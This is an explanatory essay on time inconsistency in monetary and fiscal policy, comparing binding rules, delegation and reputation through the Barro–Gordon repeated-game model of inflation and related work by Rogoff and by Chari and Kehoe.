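# Reputation in repeated games as an alternative to delegation for solving time inconsistency

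## Time inconsistency and three answers to it: rules, delegation and reputation

Time inconsistency arises when a plan that is best for someone when they announce it is no longer best for them once others have acted on it. A government that promises light taxes on new factories has a reason to tax them heavily once they are built, and investors who expect this build fewer factories. Economists have proposed three main remedies. The government can bind itself with a rule, delegate the decision to someone it cannot easily overrule, or keep its discretion and rely on its fear of losing a good reputation to make it honor its promises.

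Most of the literature concerns central banks and inflation. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, set out the general problem and showed how it could produce high inflation that benefits nobody. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reduced the inflation case to a short formula and asked whether reputation could replace a formal rule.

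### A professor who hates marking

Geršl (2005), in *Dynamic Inconsistency of Monetary Policy*, uses an example from the economist Alan Blinder. A professor wants his students to learn as much as possible but hates marking exams. At the start of term, his best plan is to announce an exam, because the prospect of one makes students study. By the eve of the exam, the students have finished studying and holding it would only give him papers to mark, so he cancels it and passes everyone.

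The professor's aims are the same on the last day as on the first, but by then the students have already studied. Students who know what he wants can foresee in September that he will cancel the exam, so they don't study. He ends up with students who haven't learned the material, and holding the exam after all would only give him marking to do as well. Even if he fully intends to hold the exam, the students know he will still have the power and the motive to cancel it when the day comes. Geršl adds that if students didn't know the professor disliked marking, he could keep announcing exams and cancelling them term after term.

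The term "time inconsistency" also covers the dieter who resolves to skip dessert and then orders it, but that is a different problem. Chari (1988), in *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design*, points out that in the older work on self-control a person's tastes change over time, whereas in policy problems tastes stay the same and the inconsistency comes from having more than one decision-maker.

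Kydland and Prescott give two examples from public policy. A government might prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but find it worthwhile to put up dams and levees if houses were already there. People know this, so they build houses, and the army engineers then build the dams and levees. With patents, it is efficient to let everyone copy an invention once it exists, but if a government always did so, there would soon be few new inventions. Kydland and Prescott remark that hardly anyone would seriously recommend deciding patent policy one invention at a time. They objected that the standard advice on inflation took the same case-by-case approach.

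Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, names two conditions that cases of time inconsistency share. People's decisions today must depend on what they expect the government to do later, and those decisions must affect others in ways that the people making them do not take into account.

### The inflation case in numbers

Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise. Workers and employers usually agree on wages some time ahead, and they build in the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to the prices firms charge, so firms hire more people and unemployment falls for a while. If prices rise as expected, wages already allow for it and employment does not change.

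Surprise inflation also helps a government that owes money, because it shrinks the real value of the debt. Barro and Gordon put the American public debt in 1981 at around $1 trillion, so that one percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. (They add in a note that the right base is the privately held part, about $700 billion, which would make it $7 billion.)

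They write the policymaker's loss in a single period as

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is actual inflation in per cent and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they set their wages. The policymaker wants z as low as possible. A year with no inflation and no surprise gives a z of zero, so a negative z is better than that. The first term, (a/2)π², is the harm from inflation itself, and a is the weight on that harm. The harm grows with the square of inflation, so 4% does four times the harm of 2%. The second term, b(π − πᵉ), is the benefit from surprise inflation, where b is the value of each percentage point. Barro and Gordon let b vary from year to year, but a fixed b is enough to show the problem.

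The first term is less well supported than the second, since Barro and Gordon admit that economists have no very convincing account of why steady inflation is so costly. If *a* is close to zero, the formula predicts a great deal of inflation.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 2, and people form their expectation before the policymaker picks inflation. Under discretion, the policymaker chooses afresh each period and takes expectations as given. A small increase in inflation adds harm at the rate aπ, which here is π, and brings a benefit at the rate b, which is 2. At zero inflation the benefit is larger, so the policymaker raises inflation until the two rates are equal, at π = b/a = 2%. This choice does not depend on what people expected, so they can easily work it out in advance. They correctly expect 2%, so there is no surprise, and the loss is ½ × 2² = 2.

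If the policymaker could instead credibly commit to zero inflation, both terms would be zero, and so would the loss. Employment would be the same as under discretion.

If people expect zero inflation and the policymaker cheats, the best choice is again 2%. The harm from inflation is still 2, but the two points of surprise are worth 2 each, so the loss is 2 − 4 = −2. Keeping the promise would give a loss of 0, so the temptation, which is the one-period gain from breaking a promise that others believe, equals 2.

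The same formula gives the loss for a fourth combination, in which people expect 2% inflation and the policymaker delivers zero. Wages are then too high for the prices firms can charge, the surprise is negative, and the loss is 0 − 2 × (0 − 2) = 4.

| | Policymaker delivers 0% | Policymaker delivers 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People expect 0% | 0 (kept rule) | −2 (cheating) |
| People expect 2% | 4 (honesty that nobody believed) | 2 (discretion) |

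In both rows, the policymaker does better by 2 with inflation at 2% than at zero. An announcement of zero inflation is therefore not credible on its own, even though everyone is better off under a rule that is kept than under discretion.

### Why cheating cannot become a habit

A government can't get the −2, the most attractive entry in the table, every year, because people would have to keep expecting zero inflation while getting 2%. Workers would see their pay buy less than they had bargained for each year, and they would raise their forecast. If they raised it to 1%, the policymaker would still pick 2%, so their forecast would be too low until it reached 2%.

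Barro and Gordon rule out only a consistent pattern of surprises that people fail to notice. Inflation can still turn out higher or lower than people expected in a given year. People don't need to forecast policy perfectly either. Kydland and Prescott argue that it is enough for them to have some idea of how policymakers respond to events. They also conceded in 1977 that economists were still debating whether people's forecasts are rational in this sense, and a public that formed its expectations by habit could be fooled for longer. The argument requires that people roughly understand policymakers' incentives and lose something when they guess wrong, which seems to describe wage bargainers fairly well.

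### Good intentions do not solve it

Some politicians want a boom before the election and leave the consequences to others, but time inconsistency arises even without them. In Barro and Gordon's model, the loss z represents the preferences of a typical citizen, and the policymaker who inflates is trying to do what that citizen wants.

Barro and Gordon argue that citizens would want surprise inflation because income taxes, unemployment benefits and similar policies lead people to work less than would be good for society as a whole. A surprise raises employment and partly offsets this effect. The public therefore benefits as well as the treasury, so in their account the temptation to inflate does not come from the policymaker having unusual preferences.

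Time inconsistency doesn't require short-sightedness either. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers how each decision affects the whole future. But people form their expectations about a decision before it is made, and nothing makes the policymaker take its effect on those expectations into account.

Stokey cautions that the private sector is not a team, since the citizens in these models have symmetrical interests rather than a single common interest. Each wage-setter would like all the others to guess inflation too low but has no reason to do so himself, even though everyone would gain if all were fooled at once.

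Policymakers who care a great deal about unemployment and little about inflation get more inflation and no less unemployment. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to their Nobel prize, explains this result. In the formula above, raising b from 2 to 3 raises inflation under discretion from 2% to 3%, but people expect the increase, so employment does not change. Electing kinder or more diligent people therefore does not remove the problem, and any remedy has to change what the policymaker can do or the consequences of doing it.

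### Rules, delegation, reputation

*Time Consistency*, a primer from the economics blog Money and Banking, defines a time-consistent policy as one where a future policymaker lacks either the opportunity or the incentive to go back on it. This distinction is useful for sorting the remedies, since rules and delegation mostly target the opportunity, while reputation leaves it in place and changes the incentive.

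**A binding rule** fixes the policy in advance and either removes the option to deviate or attaches an outside penalty to it. Chari calls whatever makes this possible a commitment technology. A law requiring zero inflation doesn't qualify by itself, since the legislature that passed it can repeal it. Money and Banking gives the example of a ban on rescuing failing banks, which is easy to pass in calm times. In the crisis of 2008, Congress passed new legislation to fund rescues, and Money and Banking expects future legislators to do the same. Kydland and Prescott suggested that rules, and changes to them, should take effect only after a delay. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that workable rules have to be simple, and that a simple rule can do more harm than discretion when something unforeseen happens.

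**Delegation** hands the decision to an agent whom the original policymaker cannot easily overrule. The standard case is a central bank with a legal mandate for stable prices and officers on long terms. New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom all reformed their central banks this way. But an insulated agent still has to decide each year, and if she has the same a and b as the public, she faces the same table and picks the same 2%. Her aims or penalties must therefore differ from the government's, which is why one well-known proposal is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. An advocate of delegation must explain why the agent will resist the temptation, and why the government, which is as tempted as before, will not pressure or replace her.

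With **reputation**, the policymaker keeps full discretion but holds back because a broken promise today would make people expect worse tomorrow. Chang (1998), in *Policy Credibility and the Design of Central Banks*, suggests that a central bank which builds an anti-inflationary reputation over time may not need institutional reform. If reputation works, it requires the least institutional change of the three remedies and keeps the freedom to respond to shocks. But a theory of reputation has to do more than assume that policymakers care about their good name. It has to show why sensible people would change their expectations after a breach, even though the policymaker's incentives have not changed, and that the resulting loss outweighs the temptation to break the promise.

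### Playing the game more than once

Reputation cannot affect a game that people play only once, because there is no later round in which others can respond to a player's choice. Economists therefore study it with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice every period and can see what happened before. The inflation game becomes a repeated game when the policymaker sets inflation every year and wage-setters look at past inflation before forming their next expectation.

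The discount factor q is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player puts today on a loss or gain one period ahead. If the player discounts the future at a rate r per year, then q = 1/(1 + r). At r = 5%, a loss of 2 next year counts as about 1.9 today. At r = 25%, q is 0.8 and the same loss counts as 1.6. A minister who expects to leave office soon may behave as if r were much higher than 25%. The discount factor matters only when today's conduct can change tomorrow's expectations, so it plays no role in the discretionary outcome worked out above, where the policymaker treats future expectations as fixed whatever he does now.

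An equilibrium is a combination of choices and expectations in which no player could do better by changing only his own conduct. When the inflation game is played once, the only equilibrium is that people expect 2% inflation and get 2%. Zero inflation is not an equilibrium, because if people expected it, the policymaker would choose 2%. In repeated games, economists usually also require that each player's plan be worth carrying out in every situation that could arise, including after a broken promise. This excludes threats and promises that nobody would act on when the time came.

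When a game has a known last period, one can find the equilibrium by backward induction, which means solving the last period first and working back to the start. Suppose everyone knows that a central bank governor will serve exactly three years and cares about nothing after that. In year three she has no later years to consider, so she picks 2% inflation, and people expect 2%. In year two she knows that her choice won't change what happens in year three, so she has no reason to choose lower inflation and picks 2% again. The same holds for year one, so repeating the game does not by itself lower inflation.

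Kydland and Prescott note that the method fails when the game has no final period, because it has to start from that period. Barro and Gordon therefore assume that nobody knows when the game will end. Chari finds that without a fixed end many more outcomes can be equilibria, sometimes including the policy the government would have chosen if it could have committed in advance.

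## Reputation as fear of punishment: the Barro–Gordon equilibrium

In Barro and Gordon's account of reputation, the policymaker announces an inflation rate each year. If last year's inflation matched what people expected, they expect the announced rate this year. Otherwise they expect the discretionary rate, b/a, which is 2% when a = 1 and b = 2. Economists call this a trigger strategy because a deviation sets off a fixed spell of distrust, which here lasts one period.

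Suppose the policymaker announces 0.67% inflation and people trust him. In year 1 he cheats and delivers 2%. In year 2 people expect 2%, and he delivers it because that is his best choice whatever they expect. Expectation and outcome match again, so in year 3 people return to expecting 0.67%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation people expect if he cheats in year 1 | 0.67% | 2% | 0.67% |
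| Inflation he delivers | 2% | 2% | 0.67% |
| His loss if he cheats in year 1 | −0.67 | 2 | 0.22 |
| His loss if he keeps the promise throughout | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Cheating makes the policymaker better off by 0.89 in year 1 and worse off by 1.78 in year 2. With a discount factor q of 0.5, the year 2 loss is equivalent to 0.89 when he decides, so he gains nothing by cheating.

### Why people would form expectations this way

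A breach doesn't change the policymaker's incentives, but people can still reasonably expect higher inflation afterwards, because each forecast turns out to be right if everyone makes it. In year 2 people expect 2% and get 2%. In an ordinary year they expect 0.67% and get 0.67%, provided the policymaker fears distrust enough to keep inflation at that rate.

Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, explains that the policymaker has no reason to surprise anyone during the year of distrust, because delivering 2% inflation minimizes his loss that year and brings expectations back down the next.

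Nobody has to organise or intend the punishment. Rogoff calls private citizens "expectations takers" because none of them can control inflation alone, and each can only try to forecast it well. A worker who forgave the policymaker and still expected 0.67% inflation in year 2 would agree to too low a wage.

Barro (1984), in *Rules versus Discretion*, admits that this kind of equilibrium has a "bootstrap character". If people base their beliefs on the policymaker's conduct, he may have reason to prove them right, but other beliefs would also be self-fulfilling, including the belief that he will always deliver 2% inflation.

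Distrust in this scheme doesn't depend on the size of the breach, so a policymaker who promised 0.67% inflation and delivered 0.7% would face the same year of distrust as one who delivered 2%. Rogoff thinks this sudden jump in expectations is perhaps the least plausible part of the theory.

Inflation below what people expected also counts as a breach. If the policymaker tried to make amends in year 2 by delivering zero inflation, he would suffer a loss of 4 that year, and people would still distrust him in year 3. He can only recover their trust by delivering the 2% they expect, which is more or less the opposite of how most people think of earning back a reputation.

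In *Comments on the Barro and Gordon paper*, Taylor finds the link between past conduct and expectations reasonable but warns that it may not exist in practice. If a committee sets policy and its membership changes every period, the old members' actions may reveal little about what the new ones will do.

### Temptation and enforcement

Suppose people believe a promised inflation rate π, which can be anywhere between zero and b/a. Whether the promise holds then depends on two quantities, temptation and enforcement.

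If the policymaker keeps the promise, there is no surprise and his loss is (a/2)π². If he cheats, his best choice is b/a, and his loss is (a/2)(b/a)² − b(b/a − π). The difference between these losses is what he gains by cheating:

temptation = (a/2)(b/a − π)²

The cost of cheating comes a period later. Distrust then gives him a loss of (a/2)(b/a)², where continued trust would have given him (a/2)π². He discounts the difference by q:

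enforcement = q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²]

A policymaker's promise is credible if enforcement is at least as large as temptation. If enforcement is smaller, the policymaker will cheat, and people who understand his position won't believe the promise to begin with.

With a = 1 and b = 2, a promise of zero inflation creates a temptation of 2 and enforcement of 2q. The cost of distrust is the same size as the gain from cheating, but it comes later and is therefore discounted by q. Since q is below 1, enforcement is always weaker than temptation. Even a patient policymaker with q = 0.9 would cheat, because the gain of 2 exceeds the discounted cost of 1.8.

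He can solve this by promising a little inflation. At q = 0.9, raising the promised rate from zero to 0.11% cuts the temptation from 2 to 1.786, because it leaves less room for surprise inflation, and each unit of surprise is worth b to him. Enforcement barely falls, from 1.8 to 1.795, because so little inflation does almost no harm, which leaves trust worth nearly as much as before. Enforcement now slightly exceeds temptation, so the promise is credible.

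### The best enforceable rule

The best rule that reputation can sustain is the one with the lowest inflation that passes the test. To find it, note that (b/a)² − π² is the same as (b/a − π)(b/a + π). Temptation and enforcement therefore share the factor (a/2)(b/a − π), and dividing both by it leaves the condition

b/a − π ≤ q(b/a + π)

The lowest rate that satisfies this is

π* = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

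Any promise between π* and b/a is also credible. Barro and Gordon assume that the policymaker announces a rate at the start and that people judge him by it, in which case he will announce π*.

| Discount factor q | Best enforceable inflation π* | Temptation and enforcement at π* | Loss each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.33% | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.67% | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.22% | 1.58 | 0.025 |
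| 0.9 | 0.105% | 1.80 | 0.006 |

Barro and Gordon describe π* as a weighted average of the ideal rule, which is zero inflation, and discretion, which is b/a. The weight on discretion is (1 − q)/(1 + q), which is one third at q = 0.5 and about 5% at q = 0.9. The policymaker delivers this intermediate rate every year, and people expect it; he doesn't alternate between honesty and cheating. The harm from inflation grows with its square, so the loss falls faster than inflation does. At q = 0.5, reputation removes two thirds of the discretionary inflation and almost nine tenths of the loss.

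The discount factor depends partly on how long a period lasts. Barro and Gordon define a period as the time for which the policymaker benefits from cheating, so if people fix wages in advance, it lasts about as long as a wage agreement. At a discount rate of 5% a year, annual agreements give q = 0.95 and π* = 0.05%. Three-year agreements give q = 0.86 and π* = 0.15%, if b/a stays at 2%. With annual agreements, a one-in-ten chance each year that the game ends also lowers q to about 0.86.

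Barro and Gordon also use the formula to explain actual inflation. Anything that raises b/a, such as a recession, a larger public debt or a war, raises π*, and they also expect q to be low in wartime. They suggest that this explains why average inflation in the United States rose along with the natural rate of unemployment over the 10 to 15 years before their paper.

Taylor replies that adding reputation makes the theory a worse explanation of high inflation, because stronger reputation effects should bring inflation closer to zero. The arithmetic supports him. At q = 0.95, reputation reduces inflation to about one thirty-ninth of the discretionary rate, so an observed rate of 5% would imply that discretion alone would have produced about 195%. One can avoid this conclusion by assuming that policymakers are very impatient or that the public never adopted the trigger strategy, but then reputation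 has little effect on inflation.

### Longer punishments

One period of distrust is an arbitrary choice. Barro and Gordon rule out only a punishment of zero length, because a policymaker who could restore his reputation instantly would lose nothing by cheating.

If distrust lasts n periods, enforcement is the discounted sum of the losses in all of them. For a promise of zero inflation, each period of distrust costs as much as cheating gains, before discounting. The promise is therefore credible when

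q + q² + … + qⁿ ≥ 1

At q = 0.9, the first two terms add up to 1.71, so two periods are enough. At q = 0.6, two periods give only 0.96, so it takes three. If distrust lasts forever, the sum is q/(1 − q), which is at least 1 whenever q is at least 0.5. Below that, even permanent distrust can't sustain zero inflation, but it still lowers the best enforceable rate. At q = 0.4, that rate is 0.4%, compared with 0.86% when distrust lasts one period.

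The Reserve Bank of Australia's survey *Time-Consistent Policy* (1988) analyses permanent distrust in a close variant of the model, in which the policymaker targets a particular level of output. It similarly finds that a government that discounts the future heavily enough will break its promise even though people will never believe it again.

Punishments can also be harsher instead of longer. Rogoff considers a single period in which people expect more than the discretionary rate, and the policymaker must deliver that higher rate to regain their trust. In the running example with q = 0.9, expecting 2.11% instead of 2% is enough to make zero inflation credible. The policymaker would save very little by delivering 2%, and he would then have to go through the punishment again. Rogoff doesn't find such punishments especially plausible here. Still, the example suggests that the result that reputation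 can never quite deliver zero inflation deserves little weight. Barro and Gordon themselves note that the result depends on their choice of loss formula.

In the basic model, lengthening the punishment appears to have no downside, because the threat keeps the policymaker honest and nobody has to carry it out. By this reasoning, the best punishment is permanent distrust, which Barro and Gordon call a form of "capital punishment".

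They resist this conclusion because real policymakers don't fully control inflation. Suppose an oil shock or a forecasting error can also push prices up, and people can't fully separate such accidents from cheating. They might then withdraw their trust whenever inflation rises above some cutoff, and an honest policymaker would sometimes lose it through bad luck. If that happened in one year out of 20 on average, permanent distrust would give him roughly a two-in-three chance of losing his reputation for good within 20 years, after which everyone would bear the cost of discretion every year. A longer punishment still deters cheating better, but one now has to set that against the damage it does when it falls on someone honest. Barro and Gordon conclude that the best length is probably finite. (A policy instrument that people can monitor closely reduces the problem, since, as Stokey notes,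 reputation then breaks down less often.)

They add that people wouldn't necessarily settle on a punishment length just because it is best. A later paper, *Monetary Policy and Reputational Equilibria*, tries to derive the length within the model. It requires that people never do better by letting a small breach pass, a condition it calls "chisel-proof", and finds that this leaves a single low-inflation outcome.

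### When surprises are worth more in some years than in others

So far b has been constant, and the best policy has been a constant inflation rate. But a government fighting a war needs revenue much more than a government at peace, so surprise inflation is worth more to it. Barro and Gordon therefore let b vary. The policymaker sees this year's b before choosing inflation, while people have already formed their expectations without knowing it.

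This doesn't require the government to be better informed than the public. People who bought government bonds before a war committed themselves based on what they expected at the time, and learning about the war when everyone else does doesn't help them. The case of wages is less clear, and Barro and Gordon mention doubts about whether it is rational for workers and employers to sign long contracts that ignore later news.

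Suppose that a = 1 and that four years in five are calm, with b = 1, while one in five is an emergency, with b = 6. The average of b is still 2. Under discretion, the policymaker sets inflation at 1% in calm years and 6% in emergencies, and people expect the average, 2%.

The ideal contingent rule, under which inflation varies with circumstances, is π = (b − b̄)/a, where b̄ is the average of b. In the example, prices fall by 1% in calm years and rise by 4% in emergencies. Average inflation is zero, so people expect zero.

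In calm years, the ideal rule requires the policymaker to let prices fall by 1%. Because people have set their wages expecting zero inflation, this causes a recession, and his loss is 1.5 when he could have had zero by keeping prices steady. Barro and Gordon say that he should "bite the bullet" and do it anyway. If he kept prices steady in calm years and still inflated by 4% in emergencies, people would expect average inflation of 0.8%. The surprise in an emergency would shrink from 4 points to 3.2, just when each point is worth most. His average loss would be −1.6, which is worse than the −2 he gets from the ideal rule. Barro and Gordon compare the low inflation of calm years to an investment in credibility, which the policymaker makes when the loss from doing so is small and draws on in an emergency.

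Reputation can't quite sustain the ideal rule, for the same reason as before. The temptation to depart from it is 2 in calm years and emergencies alike, while enforcement is 2q. When q is constant and distrust lasts one period, the best enforceable version is

π = b/a − (b̄/a) × 2q/(1 + q)

Average inflation is then (b̄/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q), the formula from the simpler case with b̄ in place of b.

| Policy | Inflation in a calm year | Inflation in an emergency | Average inflation | Average loss |
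|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule of zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Discretion | 1% | 6% | 2% | 0 |
| Ideal contingent rule | −1% | 4% | 0% | −2 |
| Reputation, q = 0.9 | −0.89% | 4.11% | 0.11% | −1.99 |
| Reputation, q = 0.5 | −0.33% | 4.67% | 0.67% | −1.78 |

Barro and Gordon also let the discount factor, q, vary from year to year. When q is unusually low, the policymaker cares less about being distrusted later, so a very low inflation rate isn't credible and the best enforceable rule allows more inflation.

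Barro's historical example is the gold standard. Governments on gold tended to suspend it in wartime, which let them raise money through inflation, and to return to it later at the old price. He argues that suspension didn't necessarily break the rules, since people could understand the rule as "gold except in major wars". Returning at the old price was probably important in enforcing that rule.

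### The argument from flexibility

The table contains the main argument for preferring reputation to a fixed rule. A fixed rule of zero inflation eliminates average inflation but also prevents the government from responding to an emergency. In this example the two effects cancel out, so the fixed rule does no better than discretion, and it would do worse if emergencies were more severe. Reputation keeps most of the benefit of low average inflation and nearly all of the ability to respond. This advantage depends entirely on how much b varies. If every year were the same, flexibility would have no value, and an enforced rule of zero inflation would be slightly better than reputation.

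In the most extreme form of the argument, as Rogoff describes it, binding governments by law is both unnecessary and unwise if they care enough about the future for reputation to restrain them. It is unwise because nobody can foresee every kind of problem a society will face, so any rule written today will fit some future situation badly. Rogoff himself thinks it premature to draw this conclusion from the models.

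A formal rule can be contingent too. A law could require prices to fall by 1% a year in peacetime and rise by 4% in a declared war. If fully enforced, it would achieve the ideal rule's −2, slightly better than reputation can. So the advantage of reputation has to come from situations that nobody could describe in advance. But in those situations people have no announced inflation rate to compare with the outcome, so they can't easily tell whether the policymaker has responded to an emergency or cheated. Reputation therefore becomes less effective at preventing cheating as events become more unusual, even though flexibility becomes more useful.

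Barro argues that events can be hard to verify even when people can describe them. People can easily confuse a justified exception with cheating, and a policymaker would be inclined to blame high inflation on some emergency. He therefore favours a fairly simple rule, with exceptions only for well-defined events such as major wars.

The example shows why limiting the exceptions in this way helps. Suppose people can't observe b and have to take the policymaker's word for it. Under the ideal rule, a policymaker who falsely claimed a war in a calm year would have to deliver 4% inflation. His loss would be 4, compared with 1.5 if he were honest, so he wouldn't do it. Now suppose the rule also allows 1% inflation in moderate emergencies, which are rare enough not to affect what people expect. In a calm year, the policymaker would like to deliver exactly 1%. By claiming a moderate emergency, he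 could do so with a loss of −0.5 and keep his reputation. With a finely graded list of exceptions, he would have an excuse for almost any amount of cheating.

Barro considers reputation an uncertain approximation to what a properly enforced formal rule would deliver. But he notes that formal rules can fail too. In 1933, the American Gold Standard Act failed to adequately protect people who held gold or had contracts written in terms of it. Governments rely on reputation more often than on formal rules, and Barro suspects this is because formal rules often cost too much to set up and enforce. For example, a government that borrows abroad usually puts up no collateral, and Barro presumes it avoids defaulting mainly because lenders would then expect it to default again.

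## Too many equilibria, and the effect of a known end

Barro and Gordon's policymaker keeps inflation at π* because he fears a year of distrust. For this to work, people have to settle on π* rather than a higher rate, they have to actually distrust him after a breach, and there always has to be a next year in which that distrust would hurt him. Critics have questioned all three premises, and some of the replies are much better than others.

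### Any rate from π* up to discretion

A promise of π is credible when b/a − π ≤ q(b/a + π). Raising π lowers the left side and raises the right side, so if π* is credible, every higher rate up to b/a is too. With a = 1, b = 2 and q = 0.5, π* is 0.67%. The policymaker would also keep a promise of 1.5%, because the temptation to break it is only 0.13 and the enforcement is 0.44.

Suppose people expect 1.5% inflation every year and withdraw their trust whenever they get anything else. The policymaker can't lower their expectations to 0.67% by delivering it, because that would cause a recession that year and lead people to expect 2% the next. He therefore keeps delivering 1.5%, although everyone would be better off at 0.67%.

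Greater patience makes better outcomes possible but doesn't rule out the worse ones. At q = 0.9, the range runs from 0.11% to 2%. The discretionary outcome of 2% is always in the range. If people expect 2% inflation whatever happened last year, the policymaker gains nothing by keeping inflation low, so he delivers 2%.

The punishment is equally undetermined. Barro and Gordon concede that they have no satisfactory way to choose among punishments of different lengths, and severity varies even more. At q = 0.9, Rogoff's harsher one-year punishment can sustain zero inflation if the inflation rate in the punishment year is anywhere from 2.11% to almost 39%.

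Such punishments can also hold inflation above the discretionary rate. Suppose people expect 5% every year, but if inflation ever differs from what they expected, they expect 10% until the policymaker delivers it. If he delivers 2% instead of 5%, he gains 4.5 that year. The year of 10% inflation then costs him 37.5 more than a normal year, or 33.75 after discounting at q = 0.9. In the punishment year he could save 32 by delivering 2%, but he would then face the punishment again, which also costs 33.75. So he keeps delivering 5% to protect his reputation for delivering it. This is an absurd description of any real central bank, but it meets every requirement of the theory.

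If a game goes on indefinitely and the players care enough about the future, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on him. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, state a version that fits the inflation game better, in which one patient player faces a series of opponents who each care only about the current round. The patient player's average payoff can then lie anywhere from the lowest his opponents can impose while still acting in their own interest to, roughly, the highest he can get when they correctly foresee what he will do.

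Having many equilibria makes the theory hard to test. Rogoff points out that inflation could rise and fall in an unchanging economy just because people expect it to. They might base those expectations on a random event unrelated to prices. The theory allows both steady low inflation and erratic high inflation under the same conditions, so a government can't use it to predict which will occur.

### A coordination problem in place of a cooperation problem

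In the one-period game, the policymaker won't cooperate, because he does better by inflating no matter what people expect. In the repeated game, he will cooperate if people's expectations give him reason to. Rogoff argues that the models replace a cooperation problem with a coordination problem. Everyone has to arrive at the same good equilibrium out of a continuous range of equilibria, and the models don't explain how they would.

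Barro and Gordon let the policymaker choose the equilibrium by announcing an inflation rate at the start. Rogoff is "extremely uncomfortable" with this, because a government has an obvious motive to make false announcements. The loss formula supports him, since a policymaker who secretly intends to deliver 2% has a loss of 2πᵉ − 2, and each point by which he lowers people's expectations reduces that loss by 2. An honest policymaker also wants low expectations, so both would announce the same low rate and people would learn nothing from it.

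If people already judge policymakers against the inflation rates they announce, an announcement can work without revealing the policymaker's intentions. It gives everyone the same rate to expect, and once they all expect it, he has reason to deliver it. But Barro and Gordon assume that people judge policymakers this way, when they need to explain why.

Rogoff thinks governments do better with concrete measures. For example, a government might fix its exchange rate under an arrangement whose collapse would also end a tariff agreement. This would probably impress people more than a speech, but it adds an outside penalty for abandoning the fixed rate. He accepts that this changes the game and leaves fewer equilibria, and in that respect it is closer to a binding rule than to reputation.

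Shared experience may coordinate people's expectations instead. Rogoff, in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, suggests that Germans' memory of hyperinflation and of the 1948 currency reform may do this, and he finds the trigger-strategy model fairly appealing in that case. He also considers whether a central bank with no real independence could still be useful because it gives people something to coordinate on, but he calls this argument "strained". People would need to agree on what to expect after a breach as well as before one, so a government would have to announce its own punishment, which few governments are likely to do. Laboratory experiments offer some evidence on which equilibrium people reach.

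### Who does the punishing

In the year of distrust, millions of wage-setters separately forecast 2% and write it into their agreements. The threat is more credible than most because nobody has to make a sacrifice to carry it out. But each person has to believe that the others have interpreted the breach in the same way. If half of them ignore it, the expected rate rises by only half as much, and the policymaker has less to fear.

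In *Sustainable Plans*, Chari and Kehoe (1990) work this out rigorously for a very large number of small private agents, using taxes in place of inflation. In each period, people receive goods, which they can consume or save, and the government then sets taxes on capital and labour. In their numerical example, each person starts a period with 10 units, every unit saved becomes 2, and the government needs 25 units per person.

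The best plan is to tax capital at 50%. Savers then get back what they put in, which is just enough to make them willing to save everything. The capital tax raises 10, and a tax on labour raises the other 15. But once people have saved, each has 20 units of capital that can no longer avoid the tax. The government could take all of it and collect only 5 from labour, which would discourage work much less. The government in this model wants what its citizens want, so it is tempted to do this for their benefit. If people foresee this, they save nothing, and the labour tax has to raise all 25.

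Chari and Kehoe show that a sequence of policies is sustainable if and only if it meets two conditions. First, people must be willing to go along with the sequence, and it must balance the government's budget. Second, at every date the government must do at least as well by continuing as by seizing what it can now and then living with zero saving forever. In their example, the best plan meets the second condition when the discount factor is at least about 0.1. When the discount factor is at least about 0.48, every level of welfare between that of the best plan and that of zero saving is also sustainable.

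So a more rigorous treatment still leaves many equilibria, but it limits how bad they can be. The worst people can do to the government is save nothing, so, unlike in the 5% inflation example, no sustainable outcome is worse than discretion.

Chari and Kehoe also explain why the standard folk theorem, which concerns a few players who can each affect the outcome, doesn't apply to their model. In the model, nobody can observe or respond to what any one private person does, so each person does what is best for himself given the taxes he expects. If people could watch one another, they could threaten to stop saving whenever a neighbour worked too little, and could then do even better than the best plan. Ruling out such monitoring seems right for a whole economy.

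Their results depend on what the government can gain from a breach. *Sustainable Plans and Debt* (1989), a companion paper on economies where the government borrows, shows that trigger mechanisms of this kind can't support the best plan when it involves positive debt. This is a serious limitation because governments that owe money are among those with the most to gain from breaking their word.

### Small breaches and second chances

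An example with q = 0.5 illustrates Rogoff's complaint about sudden jumps in expectations. A policymaker who promises 0.67% gains about 0.04 by delivering 0.7% and 0.89 by delivering 2%. Either breach leads to a year of distrust with a discounted loss of 0.89, so the penalty for the small breach is over 20 times the gain. People trying only to forecast well would surely treat the two breaches differently.

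One could assume that expectations respond smoothly, so that a small breach raises them only a little. Rogoff thinks this might rule out many of the equilibria, and he finds the assumption quite plausible. But he can't justify it rigorously, and he worries that it might eliminate the good equilibria along with the bad ones. A sharp threshold also has an advantage because, as Rogoff notes, people need a simple rule to know when a punishment should begin.

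A related objection is that people might prefer to forgive a policymaker who cheats. At q = 0.5, a year of distrust brings a loss of 2, compared with 0.22 in a normal year, and the public bears it as well as the policymaker. Everyone would gain from a fresh start, but a policymaker who could count on one would have nothing to fear from cheating. Matsuyama (2005), in *Credibility and Intertemporal Consistency*, argues that this problem is missed by the usual test of credibility, which is whether each player would carry out his plan after a breach, given what the others do. Matsuyama adds the requirement that a plan be "renegotiation-proof", a condition that game theorists first developed for games between two people.

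Millions of wage-setters can't agree to forget the past as two people could, and none of them gains by forgiving the policymaker alone. This is a good reply to the renegotiation objection, but it makes the coordination problem harder to answer. If the public is too scattered to agree on forgiveness, it's unclear how it agreed on 0.67%. And if an announcement can coordinate people on a low rate, it's also unclear why a second one couldn't coordinate them on a fresh start.

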